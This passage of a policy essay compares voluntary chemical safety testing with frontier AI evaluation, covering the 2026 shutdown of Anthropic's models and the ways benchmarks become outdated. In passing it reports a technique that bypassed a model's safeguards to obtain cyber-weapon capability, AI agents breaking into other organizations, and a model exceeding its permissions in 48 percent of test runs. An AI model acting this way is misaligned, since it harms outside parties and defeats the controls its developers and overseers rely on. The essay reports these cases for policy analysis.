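In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required for a model that good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, and no penalty appears to have been announced.

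New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The final law, which is not yet in force, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

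The fines in both states are small for companies of this size. They may still matter, because a finding that a developer broke its own published safety policy would embarrass the developer and could help people suing it.

### What Washington has tried

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government. That duty lasted about 15 months. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026).

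The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws. That December, Trump signed an order on overriding state AI laws that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The order could not cancel the laws itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats the December order as the background to Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models.

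Congress has several proposals and has passed none of them:

- Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24, 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason.
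- A House discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), dates from June 2, the day Trump signed his order on frontier models.

The Sanders and Casar bill goes far beyond a testing duty, but it would probably need one, because someone would have to test systems for the forbidden traits.

The administration prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president praised this approach at the signing of the White House Accord in September, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Stan notes that the commitments were still voluntary when the companies set their first deadlines in December.

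### What the president can do without Congress

In May 2026, Ball and Frazier examined the laws a president might use to make developers submit their models. They thought courts would probably reject the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 as a basis for mandatory review. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used, lets the government collect information from companies by inspecting their books, records and property, but Ball and Frazier doubted that this lets it require them to hand over a model.

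Trump's June order avoided the problem by making its testing process voluntary, and section 3(c) does not authorize any mandatory license or approval. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used a law that was not on Ball and Frazier's list.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two models it had just launched, Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The letter required a license before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

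*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of why this was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. By his account, Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness," according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

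Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any such technique, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives later signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The letter supports Anthropic's view of how serious the threat was, but it does not settle whether the company refused a reasonable request.

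On June 26, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the improved safeguards and agreed they were very strong. The department kept the right to bring the controls back, without defining what would justify this or offering Anthropic a hearing or an appeal.

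According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the action beforehand and that the law did not require such a review.

### Was it a working backstop?

Commerce got two models taken offline in an evening, whereas EPA took more than five years to finish its first test rule for orphan chemicals. The results of Commerce's action also included CAISI's test of the new safeguards and a commitment to deeper access before future releases.

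But a backstop is meant for companies that stay out of voluntary testing, and Anthropic had taken part. In the weeks before the launch, it had worked with the American government, the British institute and private groups to test Fable's safeguards. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) concludes that the threat of export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the voluntary process. That may be true, but the only developer the government had punished, Anthropic, was a participant.

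A threat of this kind encourages testing only if testing makes the punishment less likely. Suppose a developer thinks that refusing a government test would raise the chance of an 18-day shutdown from 5 to 25 percent. Refusing then adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 18, or 3.6 days of sales. The developer would lose less by refusing if the test delayed its release by 30 days, but less by joining if the test overlapped with its own final checks and added only a day or two. These percentages are invented, and a developer might fear a much longer shutdown, but the example suggests that the threat works best when the program requires little of developers.

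The best sign of a wider effect came on June 26, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, but it may have agreed even without that example, since it was also working with the administration on the new testing process.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did.

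Even if the courts accept the power, it is poorly suited to requiring tests. It covers foreign users, so a developer that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data. The power also does little about foreign developers, whose models are not American exports. It lets the government block access to a model but does not clearly let it order an evaluation. EPA had nearly the opposite problem under the old TSCA, because it could order tests, slowly, but found it very hard to take a chemical off the market.

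### Faster than the chemical laws, for different reasons

AI developers made their first promises to the White House in July 2023. The European testing duty began just over two years later, and SB 53 took effect after about two and a half. For chemicals in the United States, 18 years passed between the start of the HPV Challenge and the 2016 amendments to TSCA. But AI testing is still voluntary under US federal law, more than three years after the developers' first promises.

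The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the White House promises existed, and European governments and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The law's speed is therefore not a sign that legislators learned quickly from failed promises. REACH did not grow out of a failed voluntary program either.

Audits were an important source of evidence in the chemical debate, though they worked slowly. In AI, new abilities and incidents have had a more visible effect than audits. Anthropic's Mythos helped bring about the June executive order, and the AI Office questioned the two companies after their agents broke into other organizations. Rules written in response to incidents tend to address the most recent one, and the June order, for example, deals only with hacking.

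Foreign law probably helped California regulate AI developers, as it helped with chemical regulation. American developers that sell in Europe already have to evaluate their most powerful models, and those that signed the European code also write safety frameworks. California's requirements are therefore cheaper to meet and harder to call unworkable. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with CAISI.

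OpenAI's request also shows that at least one big developer wanted a single set of rules before SB 53 passed. The American Chemistry Council took that position only after several states had passed their own laws, and it then supported an act that limited state restrictions and gave EPA the power to order tests. AI companies could accept a similar exchange. But a federal law that overrode state laws without adding a testing duty would leave less regulation than now, so a company's support for "one national rule" means little unless the company says what the rule should contain.

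### The case for staying voluntary

Ball and Frazier's main argument is that a period of two or three weeks before release could be introduced quickly, because CAISI already tests models by agreement and no new law would be needed. They also argue that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could use the results to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. The agency would have to guard what developers shared as carefully as it guards reports of software flaws, or developers would stop sharing.

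In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He wrote that rules had to be adaptable because the technology was still in its infancy. The tests for AI models are also immature. METR's measurements became unreliable for the strongest models in 2026, so a law that specified those measurements would have needed rewriting.

Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, worries more about politics. If a company cannot earn money from a model until officials approve it, the officials can ask for concessions unrelated to safety. China first had companies register their algorithms, then added security assessments, and over time regulators began withholding approval until a model's answers were politically acceptable. Courts and free-speech law would make that much harder in the United States, but an administration could pressure a company it disliked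 without going that far.

### The case for a duty

A voluntary program does not bind developers that decline to join. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete, and that a law would put them on an equal footing. Under that pressure, a law that also binds its rivals puts a company at less of a disadvantage than volunteering alone. Anthropic also has an interest in the law, because it already does most of what SB 53 requires and some of its rivals do not.

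Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay published days before the Commerce Department's letter. He argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Congress will have to set the standards and the process if the federal government wants to control whether models are available.

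Neither the public nor developers have much recourse under the present arrangement. The public has no obvious penalty to invoke if a developer breaks its testing agreement with CAISI, and a developer may get 90 minutes and no hearing if the government issues an order against it. In Spencer Fane's analysis, lawyers Diana Shutzer and Nicholas Solosky argue that the threat of such orders already makes the voluntary process coercive in practice, and that companies need proper rules instead.

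BBB National Programs takes a position between the two, favoring independent industry self-regulation alongside existing law. It points out that courts and regulators often come to use voluntary standards as a reference point. The European code already works somewhat like this. The law requires an evaluation, and the code, which is easier to revise than a statute, describes how to do one. This answers much of the objection that the tests are immature.

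Loesel's objection still applies, because an official who can recall a model has leverage over its developer. But the June shutdown happened in a country with no mandatory review, so keeping testing voluntary did not prevent that kind of leverage. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would probably constrain officials more than the current arrangement does.

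## Where does the comparison between chemicals and AI models break down?

AI developers have more reason to take part in voluntary testing than chemical companies had, but their test results go out of date much sooner. Someone who relied on the chemical programs alone would probably underestimate how many developers will join, and would overestimate how long the results will stay useful.

### A handful of developers

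Hundreds of companies sponsored chemicals in the HPV Challenge, so a company could easily stay out unnoticed. Frontier AI has so few developers that Meta's absence from CAISI's list was obvious. This visibility makes developers more likely to participate, as it did for companies in the PFOA program.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, suggest that this kind of oversight may depend on an industry having few firms. They also describe how the number of AI firms could grow, because training is getting more efficient and small organizations can substantially alter a model someone else has built. Those organizations would have less money and fewer staff for testing. A very large training run would still be hard to hide, since it takes a data center full of chips.

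A developer missing from a voluntary testing program is also easier to notice than an untested model, because a company can have a testing agreement with CAISI and still release a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

### Tests that developers want anyway

A solvent maker rarely wins customers with a study of birth defects in rats, but an AI developer needs tests to show customers what its model can do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 percent on a hard mathematics test and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Microsoft gave a similar reason for accepting government testing. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, it said good tests help it understand whether its systems work as intended.

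Some safety tests also help sell the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI put that result in its launch announcement.

Developers will run many tests whether or not a government asks, so joining a voluntary program adds less work. But they have a stronger commercial reason to test for abilities customers want than for abilities that could delay a release.

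OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, shows how much the test setup can change an AI model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first, and OpenAI found that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and compressing the history instead. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), and the model produced a sixth as much text.

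A developer whose model did surprisingly badly at planning a biological attack would have less reason to look for a setting that tripled its score. Developers do make some effort to find dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tests versions without safeguards, and OpenAI reported Astra's perfect hacking score. Still, an outside evaluator with no stake in a low score is probably most useful for this kind of search.

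### Models change after the test

In the HPV Challenge, a sponsor could offer a hamster study from 1986 because the chemical had not changed since. An AI model, however, can become more capable after a test even if its developer does not modify it.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, showed how large the change can be. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and how it acts. Theirs has the model write out each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games, where it had scored 13 percent with the official setup. The model itself was the same. (It got a second attempt, with more reasoning, at any game where it scored below 80, so extra tries explain part of the gain.)

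An evaluator who used only the official setup would have badly underestimated what other people could soon get the model to do. A puzzle game is harmless, but the same could happen with a test of hacking.

Developers and customers can also retrain a model or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator may then know a lot about the original and nothing about the modified version. These changes also make it harder to learn from experience. Drug regulators can pool reports from thousands of patients because every patient took the same molecule, but two incidents with one AI model may involve quite different versions of it.

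Assessments of chemicals can also become outdated. A chemical's toxicity stays the same, but people's exposure to it can grow. EPA's estimates for new chemicals no longer held when companies made more than they had planned.

Changes to a model can also benefit the public. OpenAI could quickly fix the security flaws that CAISI found, but a manufacturer can't fix a solvent's toxicity. A timely test result is therefore more useful for an AI model than for a chemical, though an old result is less useful.

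### Tests that wear out

The OECD adopted the base set in 1989, and sponsors were still completing it in 2007. Denison could count complete data sets because everyone had agreed on what a complete one contained.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was a useful test of AI models for about six months. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and leading AI models scored under 1 percent, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Models are scored on how many moves they need compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time.

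| 2026 | Model | Games | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Unpublished | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Adapted to the developer's system | 99.9% |

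The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the model did so only with a special setup.

ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning rather than danger. If a model gets the top score on a test for danger, the result at least shows that the danger is there, but the test can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. METR and Anthropic have both had this problem with their own tests.

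Unlike chemicals, models can also learn a test, even without seeing the actual questions. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that a checker confirms. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this kind of training, deliberate or not, weakened the two earlier versions of its test. Part of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 matched a number to the right color in these puzzles, which store colors as numbers, although nobody had told it the code.

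A voluntary program for AI therefore can't settle on a list of tests and spend ten years collecting the results. Somebody has to keep paying for harder tests, and a developer could keep every promise while its results became less informative each year. The program is also harder to audit, because calculating a delivery rate requires a stable definition of what counts as delivered.

The stability of the chemical tests had a cost as well, because the base set still left out hormone disruption.

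### Fast harm and slow harm

A worker who develops cancer twenty years after handling a solvent can seldom prove the cause, so a company that skipped a safety study had little reason to fear immediate blame. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, soon faced official questions about break-ins by their agents.

Developers have more reason to test for harms that would be quick and public. The record of Responsible Care is consistent with this, since the program seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. If AI developers respond similarly, voluntary testing will work better for hacking than for slower harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which are more like the harms from chemical exposure.

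It is harder to know what to test for in AI models than in chemicals. Doctors have long known that drugs can damage the liver and how to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI, and that testers tend to examine the scenarios they have already imagined. Their example is bank stress tests, which regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis without ever trying a large enough fall in house prices.

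They also note that a drug that fails its trials goes unused and seldom hurts anyone, whereas someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. The voluntary chemical programs provide little guidance on that risk.

### What governments want for themselves

EPA wanted data on solvents to protect people from them. Governments want to protect people from AI too, but they also need to know early what a new model could do to their own computer systems or to an adversary's.

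Governments now supply skilled evaluators, secure facilities and prompt attention, and the agencies involved may become customers. These benefits should raise participation and bring results sooner.

But a security agency benefits from reading the results, not from publishing them. It also cares most about national security hazards, which probably helps explain the federal process's narrow focus. Strong government interest could lead to timely tests with high participation, but the public might never see the results.

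### How much can four programs prove?

All four voluntary testing programs for chemicals brought in much less than their organizers had hoped for. A simple way to turn a short record like this into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases:

chance that the next program falls short = (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) ≈ 83 percent

That estimate is too high because EPA ran three of the four programs under the same weak law. Counting those three as one case leaves two failures out of two, and the rule then gives a 3/4, or 75 percent, chance of failure. EPA's 33/50 and PFOA programs both met their main targets. Adding them to the original four gives 5/8, or 63 percent, although EPA asked companies in those two programs to cut pollution rather than supply data.

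The rule also assumes that AI evaluation is the same kind of case as those already counted, which is in doubt. The count alone therefore supports little more than "more likely than not."

The sample has other weaknesses. None of the four programs had a fast backstop, so we can't tell from them how companies would behave if they faced one. Three were American. All four dealt mostly with products already on sale, whose makers lost nothing by being late. New-chemical notices and food ingredients partly fill that gap, but in both cases companies mainly presented their own judgments of their own products.

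Much of the evidence comes from critics, especially Denison on the HPV Challenge, though his counts are more reliable than his organization's grades. GAO and EPA's Inspector General were not campaigning for a cause. The evidence is also biased in a less obvious way, because people tend to audit programs that seem to be in trouble. Hardly anyone wrote a report when companies quietly supplied data before EPA had finished a test rule.

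The evidence from inside the programs is much stronger, because it covers hundreds of companies and about 1,900 sponsored chemicals on the HPV list alone. Sponsors repeatedly used existing data instead of running new tests, both in the HPV program and in the two smaller American programs, probably because a new test costs money and may bring bad news. AI developers have the same reasons to avoid testing, at least when the tests are expensive and do nothing for sales. But the orphan chemicals went untested partly because several companies made the same product, and AI has no close equivalent.

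The chemical programs can therefore support a prediction about AI where the cause of an outcome is present in both industries, but not a prediction of exact rates. The HPV Challenge's delivery rate of 44 percent, for example, is no reason to expect AI companies to deliver 44 percent of their evaluations.

### What other industries suggest

Chemicals are only one possible comparison for AI, and the choice of comparison affects the conclusion. The research organization RAND observed that people already use analogies for AI to justify particular ways of governing it. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

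Microsoft commissioned a broader set of case studies and, in December 2024, brought together experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that strict testing before release gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Microsoft has an interest in how governments regulate AI, though the experts were independent and published their case studies under their own names.

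The best evidence supporting the chemical record comes from the drug industry. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to conducting 85 further studies after approval. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of the commitments, or 31 percent. They dealt with one of the most powerful regulators in the world, but they already had permission to sell. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also finds that FDA's leverage drops sharply once a drug is on the market. So an AI developer's promise to finish a test after release deserves little weight.

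Drug companies run large trials before approval because they cannot sell a drug without them. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, said in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* series that without FDA's veto there would be fewer randomized trials and weaker evidence. But the power to block a product produces tests only if the regulator routinely asks for them. EPA could also hold up new chemicals, yet it received few tests.

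Drug companies also want to stay on good terms with FDA because they will soon need approval for something else. AI developers release models every few weeks, so they too will keep dealing with the same officials. CAISI cannot block a release, but expecting these repeated dealings may still make developers more cooperative than a company that needed to sponsor a chemical only once.

The nanotechnology case study is about how much uses vary, whereas EPA's problem was getting companies to report. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Dionne describes uses that range from drug delivery and batteries to clothing and food packaging. Amanda Craig Deckard of Microsoft concluded from the study that risk varies so much between uses that testing has to look at each one. EPA's program gives her conclusion some support, since EPA learned more from the program about uses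 than about toxicity.

AI Now, which wants much tougher rules for the industry, thinks drug-style approval suits particular applications of AI better than the underlying models. The FDA already does something like this and has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. A 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, described how a similar approach could borrow from chemical law, with REACH-style registration for well-defined uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars.

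Testing a model for each use makes sense when the user is a hospital or a bank, but it works less well for hacking or biological weapons, because a person who wants to misuse a general-purpose model will not register that use. For those hazards, someone has to test the model itself, as the HPV Challenge tested chemicals regardless of what products they went into.

Cybersecurity offers a more hopeful comparison. In the final episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Craig Deckard described how outside researchers look for flaws in released software and report them privately to the company, which sometimes pays a reward. These practices may have developed partly because software was tested so little before sale. They suggest that voluntary cooperation can work well when outsiders can examine the product and the company can fix it. Developers can fix AI models that they run on their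 own computers. If anyone can download a model, outsiders can examine it, but the developer can't repair the copies.

Industries have also reached mandatory testing in different ways. Microsoft found that the strict systems often followed well-documented failures. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to act after sale. Crises later helped drive the addition of review before sale in the 1930s and of required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Chemical law developed less in response to any single disaster than to years of missing data and pressure from other governments. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could also learn gradually from lighter rules, but they warn that the most severe AI risks could be hard to recover from if they materialize.
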